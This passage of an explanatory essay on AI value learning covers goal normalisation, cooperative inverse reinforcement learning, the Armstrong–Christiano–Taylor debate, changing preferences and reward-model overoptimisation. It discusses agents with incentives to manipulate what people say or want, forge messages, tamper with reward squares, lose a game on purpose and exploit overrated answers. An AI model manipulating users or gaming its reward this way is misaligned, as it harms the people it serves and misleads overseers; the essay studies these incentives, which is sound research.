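|---|---|---|
| Min-max | Tie | Tie |
| Mean-max | Tie | Bakes |
| Variance | Tie | Kills |

The second flavour raises the cake function's average score closer to the maximum, so mean-max normalisation enlarges the function. It also spreads the scores out more, so variance normalisation shrinks the function. Neither change is related to what the user wants.

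Armstrong also worries that irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal, can affect variance normalisation. If the agent will see the ink before acting, it has extra policies that depend on the colour, and these change the spread of scores. Min-max normalisation avoids both problems, but it depends on the worst thing the agent could do. One commenter objected to letting such remote possibilities determine behaviour. Another pointed out that nobody can list all the policies of a realistic agent, whereas variance is easy to estimate from a sample.

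Dividing by attainable value also makes a goal's weight depend on the agent's abilities. If a better oven lets the agent bake ten cakes instead of one, each cake counts for a tenth as much. An agent that recalculated its scale after each such change would weigh the same cake against the same death differently from one day to the next. It could also influence which goal it favours by gaining or losing a skill.

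Recalculating the scale for each decision can even make an agent's choices go round in a circle. MacAskill and colleagues prove this with three options and three theories, which could equally be an assistant's three guesses about what its user wants:

| | Guess 1 (credence 40%) | Guess 2 (credence 30%) | Guess 3 (credence 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Note | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Slides | 2 | 1 | 0 |

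When there are only two options, normalisation reduces each guess to a preference for one of them, so the assistant chooses the option favoured by guesses with the greater total credence. It chooses the note over the report by 70% to 30%, the slides over the note by 70% to 30%, and the report over the slides by 60% to 40%. If it would pay a little for each swap, it could pay repeatedly and end up with the document it started with. On the fixed scale in the table, the expected scores are 0.9 for the report, 1.0 for the note and 1.1 for the slides, so its preferences don't form a circle.

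MacAskill and colleagues therefore prefer to set the scale once, across all the decisions the agent might face, weighted by how likely each decision seemed before the agent had any evidence. This also allows some decisions to matter more under one goal than under another. But it is much harder to apply, because the agent needs to know roughly where an option ranks among everything it might ever have been able to do. If the agent updates the weights as it learns, it may choose one option while knowing it will later wish it had chosen another.

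## Does an agent that treats human values as a fixed unknown escape the bias?

Many researchers think that the steering described so far comes from setting up the problem wrongly. In their view, what a person wants is a fact that was already true before the agent did anything. What the person says is only evidence of this fact, as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature. Holding the thermometer in your hand raises the reading without warming the room. In the same way, steering what the person says doesn't change what they wanted, so an agent that understands this has no reason to do it.

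The office assistant earned 9 points by staying silent because its designers had made the note goal correct by default. Suppose they instead tell it that the user already wants one document or the other, with the same 70% chance of a report, and that messages are only evidence. The assistant could forge a message asking for a short note. But it knows that the forged message will appear whichever document the user wants, so its probabilities stay at 70% and 30%. The best it can then do is write a note, for an expected score of 4.1, while an honest question is still worth 5.7. More generally, if θ stands for what the person wants, a plan π is worth

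value of π = Σ_θ P(θ) × E[R_θ | π, θ]

Here P(θ) is the probability the agent assigns to θ before it acts, so no plan can change it. An answer helps only if it lets the agent choose later actions that suit the true θ, and a forged answer can't do that.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The standard model of this kind is a game played by a person and a robot, introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A value θ, which determines the reward function, is drawn at random before the first move and never changes. Only the person sees θ, but the robot knows how likely each value was. On each turn both act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward, calculated from the true θ.

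The robot's goal of earning reward for the person is therefore fixed from the start, and the robot learns only what that involves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a robot that watches someone make coffee and ends up wanting coffee itself. They also prove that the person and the robot can act optimally using policies that depend only on the state of the world and the robot's current probabilities for θ.

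In this game, the person has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, she first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose that every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and that hers is 0.52. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. A robot that assumes she is working as if alone will infer from two paperclips that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and will make 90 more paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot takes this as a sign that she cares about both, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own two items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

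The robot can interpret the person's choice correctly only if it knows how she chooses. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that, in games of this type, how the robot's beliefs change after an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what she would have done with a different goal. The robot can't see this policy, so somebody has to make an assumption about it.

### Direct learning

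Everitt and colleagues support the fixed-unknown view without modelling the user as a player in a game. They draw diagrams with an arrow wherever one thing can affect another, then trace the routes by which the agent's actions could raise its reward. In a design they call direct learning, the reward depends on the state of the world and on the intended reward function, which the agent can't alter. The user's messages affect the reward only through the agent's later choices. The agent can therefore gain from changing the messages only if the change makes them more informative about the intended reward function.

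This result depends on three assumptions:

- The messages don't affect the world directly. If a colleague also reads the user's replies and acts on them, the assistant may try to obtain whichever reply makes the colleague most useful.
- The intended reward function carries no information about how the world will behave. Otherwise the agent may want messages for what they reveal about something else, such as the user's plans.
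- The reward doesn't depend on the messages themselves. The child who wanted a cookie broke this assumption, because taking one after a parent had said no was worse than taking one without asking.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the design with a small grid in which an agent should bring diamonds, not rocks, to a goal area. The program that calculates its reward initially gives rocks a higher reward than diamonds, which is a mistake. The agent can visit the user, who corrects the program, or step on two squares that switch the reward for each object between −1 and 1. An ordinary reward maximiser sets both rewards to 1 and collects everything. A direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy visits the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. It ignores the two squares because they give it no information about what the user intends.

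The direct learner behaves well because it can tell which sources to trust. It does this using a likelihood, a rule that gives the probability of each message for each possible goal. The agent's designers have to specify this rule, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn the rule from experience. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive it by assuming that the person pursues the goal more or less rationally. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't cover messages the agent has tampered with.

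### The exchange under Armstrong's essay

Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argued that both ordinary and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning leave the person underspecified. The cooperative model specifies little about the person except that they know the reward function. If an agent models people as perfectly rational and can also manipulate them, Armstrong wrote, it can force them to confirm whichever reward function is easiest to maximise. He thought a wider choice of models of people wouldn't help, because the agent would steer that choice too, and terms such as "bias" would come to mean whatever suited it.

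Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, challenged this in the comments, asking whether anyone had seen an implementation that would behave this way. If the person's values are fixed before the agent's first action, ordinary Bayesian updating already guarantees that no action can shift the agent's expected view of them.

Christiano argued that even a badly wrong model wouldn't produce manipulation. Suppose the designers assume that people always report their wishes correctly, and the agent can make someone say that they like death. If the agent understands that its own action produced the words, it learns nothing from them. If it doesn't understand this, it will believe the words, but it won't know it can cause them, so it won't try to. He wrote, "I literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior," except in two cases. Designers could directly specify how the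 agent updates on what it observes, without deriving the update from a model, or they could use a model in which the agent's actions affect people's preferences. He thought people would do neither.

Another commenter, Jessica Taylor, who posts as jessicata, gave an example with numbers. An agent thinks there is a 40% chance that a certain person likes heroin. Heroin is worth 5 to the person if they like it and −5 if they don't, and going without is worth 0. Whether or not the agent administers the drug, it expects the person to say afterwards which they prefer, and to be right 80% of the time. Then

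giving heroin = 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1

The agent doesn't give the drug, and it would learn just as much either way. It expects someone who has been given heroin to say they like it with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. This prediction may be badly wrong, since the drug could make almost anyone ask for more, but the agent can't exploit an effect it doesn't foresee.

Taylor then worked out what kind of agent would do what Armstrong feared. It would need two models that disagree, an accurate one for predicting what people say and the original one for interpreting it. Suppose the accurate model predicts that anyone given heroin will certainly say they like it. The other model still treats this statement as 80% reliable:

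P(likes heroin | says so) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73

giving heroin ≈ 0.73 × 5 + 0.27 × (−5) ≈ 2.3

This agent gives the drug. It predicts the statement and predicts that it will believe it. Taylor said that this design was inconsistent with the published work on inverse reinforcement learning and that, as far as she knew, nobody had advocated it. Christiano asked why anyone would build two models when the one that interprets behaviour also predicts it.

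Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learner, also from 2016, likewise predicts its sensor readings with one set of beliefs and interprets them with another, because its designers may be unable to tell it when the sensor is faulty. The chess agent that lost on purpose exploited the difference between the two sets of beliefs. So Taylor and Christiano correctly identified the source of the manipulation, but designers can end up with an agent that has this mismatch for a practical reason.

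### A statement at gunpoint

Armstrong replied that Taylor's reconstruction was not what he had in mind. In his example, an agent threatens someone with a gun and asks them to report that they are maximally happy. A sensible model of people would imply that the person is lying. But an agent that assumes everyone is rational and truthful concludes that the person enjoys being threatened. Similarly, if someone forces heroin on people, the agent might conclude that they like it.

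Such an agent makes accurate predictions and needs only one model. It also treats the reward function as fixed, but that function contains a condition. In the cake example, it might be "each cake is worth 1, unless the programmer has been forced to say 'death', in which case each death is worth 1." An agent that believes this, and can make one cake or three deaths, gets 1 for baking and 3 for forcing the programmer to say "death" and then killing. The incentive to favour the easy goal now comes from the reward function rather than the learning process, since the agent is already certain of its goal and isn't trying to change its beliefs about it.

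This case arguably falls under Christiano's second exception, because what the programmer wants at a given moment depends on what the agent has done. The agent could infer this dependence, even if the designers didn't deliberately build it in, because no other hypothesis available to it fits how people behave under threat. This would require a set of hypotheses that includes such conditional preferences but omits the explanation that frightened people lie. Designers would probably remember to include lying at gunpoint, but they might easily overlook how flattery, fatigue or a leading question affects what people say.

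Christiano responded to the general worry by saying that an agent with a bad enough model will perform badly anyway, and that adding a second model doesn't look like a promising repair. He agreed that it is very difficult to specify how people's behaviour relates to their preferences, and doubted that it would be possible. But he thought Armstrong should then criticise inverse reinforcement learning for needing such a model, not for manipulating people once it had one. Armstrong accepted that fixing values before the agent acts would remove the bias, but said that he hadn't seen a decent Bayesian proposal for doing so, and that most existing proposals for value learning violate this condition. By the end, they disagreed mostly about whether a workable model was likely enough to take as a starting point.

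More data won't necessarily supply the model of the person. Taylor noted that a person who likes apples behaves exactly like a person who doesn't like them but irrationally acts as if they did. Mindermann and Armstrong examine the general problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* and find that observing someone's behaviour can't settle it. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) present a method for solving the cooperative game that is faster and no longer requires the person to be rational. This lets designers use a more realistic model of the person if they have one.

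### When the person changes

Both sides in 2016 assumed that a person has settled values to find. Suppose Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse if she later asks for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. It soothes her, she goes back to fast food, and she is truly satisfied. The assistant hasn't misread any evidence. Carroll and colleagues use this example to introduce their model of changing preferences, the dynamic reward Markov decision process. Two of them, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, also worked on the original cooperative model.

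An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. In Carroll and colleagues' version, each state of mind has its own reward function, as in the cases of Bob and Derek. They say a policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the sequences of reward functions the person might go through, compared with a system that does nothing. A way of scoring the system creates an incentive to influence if every policy that is optimal under that score influences the person.

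In one of their examples, Diana is lying tired on the couch, looking at her phone, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. A nudge makes her energised, and if the trainer does nothing she is tired on the next turn. She rates the trainer's actions as follows:

| | Trainer does nothing | Trainer nudges |
|---|---|---|
| Diana is tired | 10 | −100 |
| Diana is energised | −100 | 100 |

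Suppose the trainer's score on each turn is Diana's rating at that moment. Over n turns,

always doing nothing = 10n

always nudging = −100 + 100 × (n − 1) = 100n − 200

Over two turns, doing nothing scores 20 and nudging scores 0. Over three turns, nudging scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30, and over ten turns the scores are 800 and 100. The trainer can never get more than 10 per turn from a tired Diana, but it can get 100 per turn from an energised one. Every optimal policy over three or more turns therefore accepts a single penalty of 100 to make her easier to please, so the score creates an incentive to influence her. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for changes that can't be reversed. If the long-run average rating after the change is higher than any the system could get without it, then over a long enough period every optimal policy will bring the change about.

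Better inference wouldn't remove this incentive, because the trainer already knows both of Diana's reward functions exactly. Having the trainer plan over a shorter period would help here, but not in every case. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender system whose users enjoy clickbait at first and then lose trust in its recommendations. That system has an incentive to show clickbait if it plans only one step ahead, but not if it plans far enough ahead to account for the loss of trust.

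Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana. But her case has the same ratings, actions and transitions as that of Bob, whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. If the right choice is to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, no formula that uses only ratings and transitions can make both choices, so someone has to decide which changes are legitimate.

### Can the changes be folded into one fixed goal?

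A defender of the fixed-unknown view can reply that Diana was tired, but her deeper preferences about how she would like to be treated when tired and when energised never changed. This reply has some force, because Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from that person in their current state of mind. That can include moods, hunger and mistaken beliefs, which many people wouldn't call preferences.

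Carroll and colleagues also prove that a single fixed reward function can always represent the standard the designers choose, much as one function over histories could reproduce the choices of any learning process. But the designers have to choose the standard first. The function for "Diana's rating at each moment" still rewards the trainer for changing her, even though it is just as fixed as the function for "what Diana would want on reflection".

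To learn the second function, designers would need either a model that accounts for every bias in Diana's feedback or feedback that Diana gave while fully informed, calm and impartial. Carroll and colleagues doubt that either is achievable. In the 2016 exchange, Christiano described a less direct approach, which he understood to be Stuart Russell's. People have preferences about how to deliberate, so an agent could learn these and then carry out the deliberation, without trying to learn every complex value directly. The fixed unknown would then be how a person prefers to make up their mind. A system that could also influence this preference would face the same problem again.

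The later paper *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives efficient methods for cases where the sequence of preferences is settled in advance. With these methods, the person and the assistant together earn at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies could have earned, apart from a shortfall that becomes negligible per round. The paper also proves that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist well if preferences can react to earlier rounds. These results support the fixed-unknown approach when the assistant can't affect what the person wants next.

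Other researchers ask which changes in people's preferences a system should follow. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preferences from those an AI system should perhaps ignore. It argues that designers need to understand what caused a change before they can tell whether it is legitimate. For example, someone who simplifies their reasoning after many similar choices may have reached a considered view, or may have stopped looking at all the information. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system tied to people's past preferences will become misaligned as society changes. *Constructive Alignment* adds that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, we can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that shaped what they want.

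### Facts that would settle a particular case

Designers can test Christiano's claim directly on a system that keeps explicit probabilities for its candidate goals. They can choose an action that would influence what people say, have the system predict the replies, and average the probabilities it would hold after each one. In Taylor's example, the one-model agent assigns a 40% chance that the person likes heroin, both before giving the drug and on average afterwards. The two-model agent expects its probability to rise to 73%, so designers can detect its incentive to give the drug before anyone is harmed.

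An agent like the one in the gunpoint example could pass this test, so designers also need to examine what it believes. They could check how it interprets statements made under pressure, and whether any likely reward function assigns more reward after the agent has done something to the person. Treating values as fixed does not protect people if the agent explains a forced statement by supposing that they like to be forced.

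To check whether people's preferences are stable enough to treat as fixed, designers could compare how preferences develop among people who use the system and similar people who don't, over the period for which the system plans. A route planner is unlikely to change whether a driver minds hills, so treating that preference as fixed seems safe. An AI companion or a news feed may change its users' preferences within weeks. If later ratings also count towards its score, it has the trainer's incentive. Carroll and colleagues point out that a person whom the system has already changed may sincerely ask for more of the same, so retraining on fresh feedback wouldn't necessarily correct the problem.

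## Does inferring goals from human behaviour favour goals that are already satisfied?

An agent can end up with a convenient goal without influencing anybody, as the office assistant did when it inferred from old files that its user wanted short notes. Its inference method assumed that people mostly get what they want, and inverse reinforcement learning relies on assumptions of this kind.

### Three goals that fit the same behaviour

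Suppose a retired man, Walter, has a living room, a kitchen and a garden. Each hour he decides where to spend the next one, and he always picks the living room. A household robot considers three reward functions, each of which gives him a reward for every hour in each place. The robot could also build a ramp to the garden:

| Reward function | Living room | Kitchen | Garden | Walter's reward now | Best reward with a ramp |
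|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Content | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Misses the garden | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives a test for whether a reward function makes observed behaviour optimal. As The Gradient sets it out, the test compares the person's usual choice with a single departure from it. If Walter can walk to all three places, a reward function passes when

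R(living room) ≥ R(kitchen) and R(living room) ≥ R(garden)

The indifferent function passes because 0 ≥ 0, and it would pass for any other behaviour too. The content function also passes. The third function fails, because a man who valued the garden at 10 would go there.

Now suppose the garden steps are too steep for Walter, and the robot knows this. He can't choose to go outside, so the second condition no longer applies and all three functions fit his behaviour. They differ on the ramp's value, which is 9 points an hour if he misses the garden and zero otherwise.

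The garden function has the highest attainable value, so an agent that could steer its evidence would push towards it. The indifferent and content functions have lower attainable values, but they are easy to satisfy in another sense, because they have no shortfall, meaning no gap between the attainable value and the reward Walter already gets. A fitting method that favours a small shortfall can therefore push the inferred goal in the opposite direction from an agent that steers towards a high score.

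### How the methods choose among the fits

Ng and Russell, who look for the widest gap between the observed behaviour and the alternatives, limit the size of the rewards, since otherwise that gap could grow for ever. They can also add a penalty that favours small rewards. If Walter can reach all three places and each reward must lie between −1 and 1, their rule maximises

3 × [R(living room) − the larger of R(kitchen) and R(garden)] − λ × (sum of the sizes of the three rewards)

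The 3 appears because the rule adds up the gap for each place where Walter might be, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is below 1.5, the best choice is 1 for the living room and −1 for both other places. Between 1.5 and 3, the best choice is the content function, and above 3 it is zero everywhere. The rule chooses zero only when the penalty is heavy, but the other two choices both make Walter's present situation the best possible. If the steps are too steep, the garden is left out of the comparison but still counts towards the penalty, so even a tiny penalty sets its reward to 0.

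Maximum-margin planning, a later method that Songhwai Oh covers in a robotics course, requires the observed behaviour to earn more reward than each alternative by a set margin. It allows exceptions but penalises them. A reward of zero everywhere provides no margin, so it incurs the full penalty, which discourages that answer without forbidding it. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the method struggles when no reward function makes the behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. This happens often, because people make mistakes and models are incomplete.

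Their own method treats behaviour as noisy. The probability of a plan is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward, so better plans are more likely but not certain. If Walter could choose only between the living room and the kitchen, and chose the living room nine times in ten, the difference in reward between the two rooms would be ln 9, or about 2.2. A reward of zero everywhere predicts an even split, so it no longer fits unless he chooses each room equally often.

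However, another trivial answer is still possible. Rawat and Rust note that a closely related model always fits perfectly if the reward for an action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. For Walter, that is about −0.1 for choosing the living room and −2.3 for choosing the kitchen. With this reward function, every situation has the same total value, so the consequences of his actions never affect his choice. If the living-room door suddenly led to the cellar, the model would still predict that he went through it nine times in ten.

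Designers can exclude this answer by restricting the form of the reward. Ziebart and colleagues built it from features, which are measurable properties of a situation. They fitted a model to the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 features such as road type, speed and turns. On trips held back for testing, its predicted routes matched an average of 79% of the actual distance, compared with 72% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. Features also make it possible to infer something about places a person never visits. If Walter always sits at the sunny end of the sofa, a reward for sunshine would count in favour of the garden.

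Bayesian methods assign a probability to each of many reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a small environment in which at least three reasonable reward functions explain the same behaviour, each with its high reward in a different place. In their model, as in that of Ziebart and colleagues, better actions are more likely, so a reward function that is zero everywhere becomes less probable when a person consistently prefers one option, but it is not ruled out. If Walter chooses the living room over the kitchen ten times, the probability of those choices under this reward function is only 1 in 1,024, because it makes the two rooms equally likely each time.

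The robot's estimate of how much Walter would like places he can't reach comes from its prior. Suppose the robot starts with every reward between −1 and 1 equally likely, independently for each place, and assumes that Walter never chooses wrongly. When he chooses the living room over the kitchen, their average rewards move to 1/3 and −1/3, while the garden's stays at 0. Ramachandran and Amir prove that an agent which must pick a policy without learning more should pick the one that is best under the average reward function. A robot that had to decide where Walter spent his day would therefore keep him indoors, although there is a one in three chance that he would like the garden best.

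That decision is sensible because we know Walter prefers the living room to one other place, but we don't know that he prefers the garden to any. But a ramp would let Walter decide for himself, and the better of the two places is worth 1/2 on average. The robot should build the ramp if doing so loses less than 1/6 of a point an hour. It would miss this opportunity if it treated the average function as Walter's known goal.

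Ramachandran and Amir also show that, when the person's behaviour is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's rule is equivalent to picking the most probable reward function under a prior that peaks at zero. Penalising large rewards therefore amounts to assuming that most things matter little to the person. That assumption may be reasonable for a robot arm with one target, but Walter's behaviour provides no evidence for it.

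### Why simplicity can't separate goals from mistakes

All these methods assume that people choose well, or at least make better choices more often than worse ones. Mindermann and Armstrong ask what happens without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) is the observed policy, which they assume the learner already knows completely.

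Every reward function then fits the person's behaviour when paired with some planner. For any goal, we can suppose that the person has it but would behave the same way whatever their goal was. Scientists usually prefer simple explanations when many fit, so Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of each pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Preferring simpler pairs doesn't help. Any pair that fits the behaviour yields the policy once we add one short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a short program can also turn the policy into certain degenerate pairs, which explain the behaviour without giving useful information about the person's goal. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any fitting pair can be.

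For Walter, suppose now that he could manage the steps but exaggerates the danger. The table compares that plausible account with the three degenerate pairs and with a reversed version of itself:

| Account of Walter | How he plans | What he wants | Shortfall per hour | What it implies for a robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants nothing | Acts the same whatever he wants | 0 for everything | 0 | Every action is equally good |
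| Fully rational, and wants exactly what he does | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for his usual action, 0 for others | 0 | Let him carry on |
| Fully anti-rational, and wants anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for his usual action, 0 for others | 1 | Stop his usual behaviour |
| Plausible | Plans well but exaggerates the danger of the steps | Living room 1, kitchen 0, garden 10 | 9 | Help him into the garden |
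| Plausible, with signs reversed | Plans as if his goal were its opposite | Living room −1, kitchen 0, garden −10 | 1 | Move him to the kitchen |

The reversed account is about as simple as the plausible one, because they differ by only two minus signs. So a robot can't even use simplicity to decide whether to help Walter into the garden or keep him out of it.

Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the plausible account is more complex than the degenerate ones because it has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to contain many such details. This claim is a conjecture, which they support by noting that people disagree about what is rational and that nobody has found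 a simple formula for it. The comparisons also depend on the programming language, because a language designed for the purpose could make the plausible account very short.

People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour alone, and that designers will have to build some of these into their systems. Existing methods fix the planner in advance, so the result doesn't imply that they return degenerate pairs, but it does imply that no amount of data about behaviour can justify their choice of planner.

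### From ambiguity to satisfied goals

Ng and Russell, Ziebart and colleagues, and Mindermann and Armstrong all point out that many goals can fit the same behaviour. The claim that fitting favours goals the person has already satisfied is an inference from their results, not one of their findings. Mindermann and Armstrong's Occam's razor result does not support this inference by itself. Two of its three degenerate pairs of planner and reward leave an agent nothing to improve, but the anti-rational pair is just as simple and would give it plenty to do.

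The extra step is to assume that people choose well. This excludes the anti-rational pair but not the one in which Walter wants exactly what he does. More generally, a method that requires behaviour to be optimal can accept only goals that the person already pursues as well as the model allows. If the model includes a choice that the person doesn't have, the method treats their failure to take it as a sign that they don't want it. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that when a model leaves out part of the situation, the learned reward can reflect people's beliefs and constraints as well as their preferences. For example, a commuter who drives because no bus runs may appear to love driving. The agent that concludes people enjoy being threatened at gunpoint makes the same kind of mistake.

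If the model does include the obstacle, we cannot learn directly from behaviour about what lies beyond it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for a standard model of noisy behaviour, that changing the rewards of situations the person never reaches does not affect the fit. If those rewards are set to zero by default, the unreachable goal looks unimportant.

This pull is limited because people's efforts can reveal goals they haven't achieved. Suppose Walter tries the steps every morning, that each attempt loses him 0.1 points, and that he thinks it has a one in fifty chance of getting him outside for an hour. The attempt makes sense only if that hour is worth at least 5 points more to him than an hour indoors, so the content function no longer fits his behaviour. Similarly, a taxi driver on the way to an address reveals a goal before reaching it. The goals most likely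 to be missed are those that people have given up on or have never had a chance to pursue.

An agent may also be able to do more than the person it learns from. Google Maps found better routes by learning travellers' preferences, even though inverse reinforcement learning generally assumes that people already choose well. Travellers can choose well among the routes they know and still benefit from being shown another.

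The zero function also doesn't necessarily stop an agent from acting. A learner that assigns 90% probability to the zero function and 10% to the one in which Walter misses the garden will rank places exactly as if it were sure of the second, because the zero function adds nothing to any score. It will only be less willing to bear the cost of a ramp. But if the method returns only the zero function, the agent has no reason to help Walter or to avoid harming him.

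### What narrows the set

Seeing how a person behaves in new circumstances can help a great deal. Rawat and Rust report a proof that two environments are enough to identify rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in them and the person fits a standard model of noisy choice. For Walter, the second environment might be his daughter's bungalow, which has a level garden. If he spends every afternoon outside there, the content function no longer fits his behaviour. Economists often fix the reward of one action in each situation instead. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) lists this as one of two standard ways to make the answer unique. Rawat and Rust caution that if the fixed value is wrong, the model will still fit perfectly but may give wrong predictions when circumstances change.

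A learner can also compare several people, none of whom has to be an expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) sets a limit on how far each person may fall short of the best behaviour, then keeps only the reward functions that satisfy every limit. This works if the people share a goal, which is plausible for drivers learning to park but less so for retired men choosing where to sit. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers preferences from someone who is still learning, without the usual assumption that a person's behaviour follows a fixed rule. It assumes less than earlier work, which required the person to be noisily optimal or to exploit whatever currently looked best.

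Other researchers model particular human weaknesses. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains some apparently irrational behaviour as the result of imperfect memory. With such a model, a robot could consider whether Walter stays indoors because he has forgotten that his son fitted a handrail. The method assumes that the person and the learner know how the environment works, and the paper describes its memory model as probably too simple for realistic, sophisticated agents.

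People tend to value the near future more than standard models of behaviour allow, and many avoid risk. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that even very mild errors in the model of behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Their longer study, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), works out which errors the common models can tolerate. It also cites experiments in which more accurate models of behaviour led to more accurate rewards, so better psychology helps, though no realistic model will be free of error. These results concern errors in any direction and do not show that the inferred goals are usually too easy to satisfy.

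Observation alone may not reveal a bias. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) shows that a biased user in one environment can look exactly like an unbiased user in another environment with a different scale, and uses intervention to get the missing information. The robot could build Walter's ramp and see whether he uses it, which might reveal more than another year of watching him in the living room. But if he still stays indoors, the robot won't know whether he dislikes the garden or is afraid of the ramp. If the robot coaxed him to use the ramp, it would change the behaviour it was trying to learn from.

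## Do reward models trained on human choices lean toward easily earned reward?

Walter's robot could only watch what he did, so it learned almost nothing about places he never went. Developers of language models can ask people to compare any two answers a model can write. But the reward model they fit to those choices must also score a vast number of answers that nobody has compared, and training pushes the language model towards whichever answers score highest.

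### Fitting scores to choices

The Bradley–Terry model turns the scores of two answers, r₁ and r₂, into a probability:

P(person picks answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Developers look for the reward function r that makes the recorded choices most probable. They usually work with the log-likelihood L(r), which is the sum of the logarithms of each choice's probability. It is never above zero, and a value nearer zero means a better fit. If people picked answer 1 in eight out of ten comparisons, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is ln(8/2), or about 1.4, and L is −5.0. Equal scores would give −6.9.

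L(r) doesn't depend on attainable value, so this method doesn't favour a reward function for being easy to satisfy, but the rewards it learns can still be wrong. If people compared two answers only twice and picked the first both times, the fit keeps improving as the gap between the two answers' rewards widens, so the choices don't determine how large the gap should be. A reward model is also a single neural network that scores every answer, so it may give an answer a high score merely because it resembles answers people chose before.

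### Searching for overrated answers

Errors in the scores matter more once somebody picks the option with the highest score. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. In their illustration, quoted in the online article *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. With 100 such options it would average about 2.5, and with 1,000 about 3.2.

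The attainable value in this example is 0, but anyone who relies on the estimates will expect 0.85 or more. A reward function fitted to noisy choices therefore tends to look easier to satisfy than the true one.

Choosing the highest-scoring answer can still improve quality. Suppose the answers also differ in true quality, with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are independent of quality. The best-scoring answer out of 100 then has a score of about 3.5 and a true quality of about 1.8, so the developer gets about half the improvement that the scores indicate.

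For quality to fall, the errors have to be worst among the answers that optimisation favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a more harmful error. A model gives one of three answers to a prompt:

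| Answer | Original probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Poor but overrated | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly and is wrong only about the rare one. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(k × score) and rescales, where k is the strength of optimisation:

| k | Probability of the overrated answer | Average score | Average true quality |
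|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Light optimisation mostly replaces fair answers with good ones, but heavy optimisation replaces the good ones with the overrated answer. The score then keeps rising while quality drops below its starting level, which researchers call overoptimisation.

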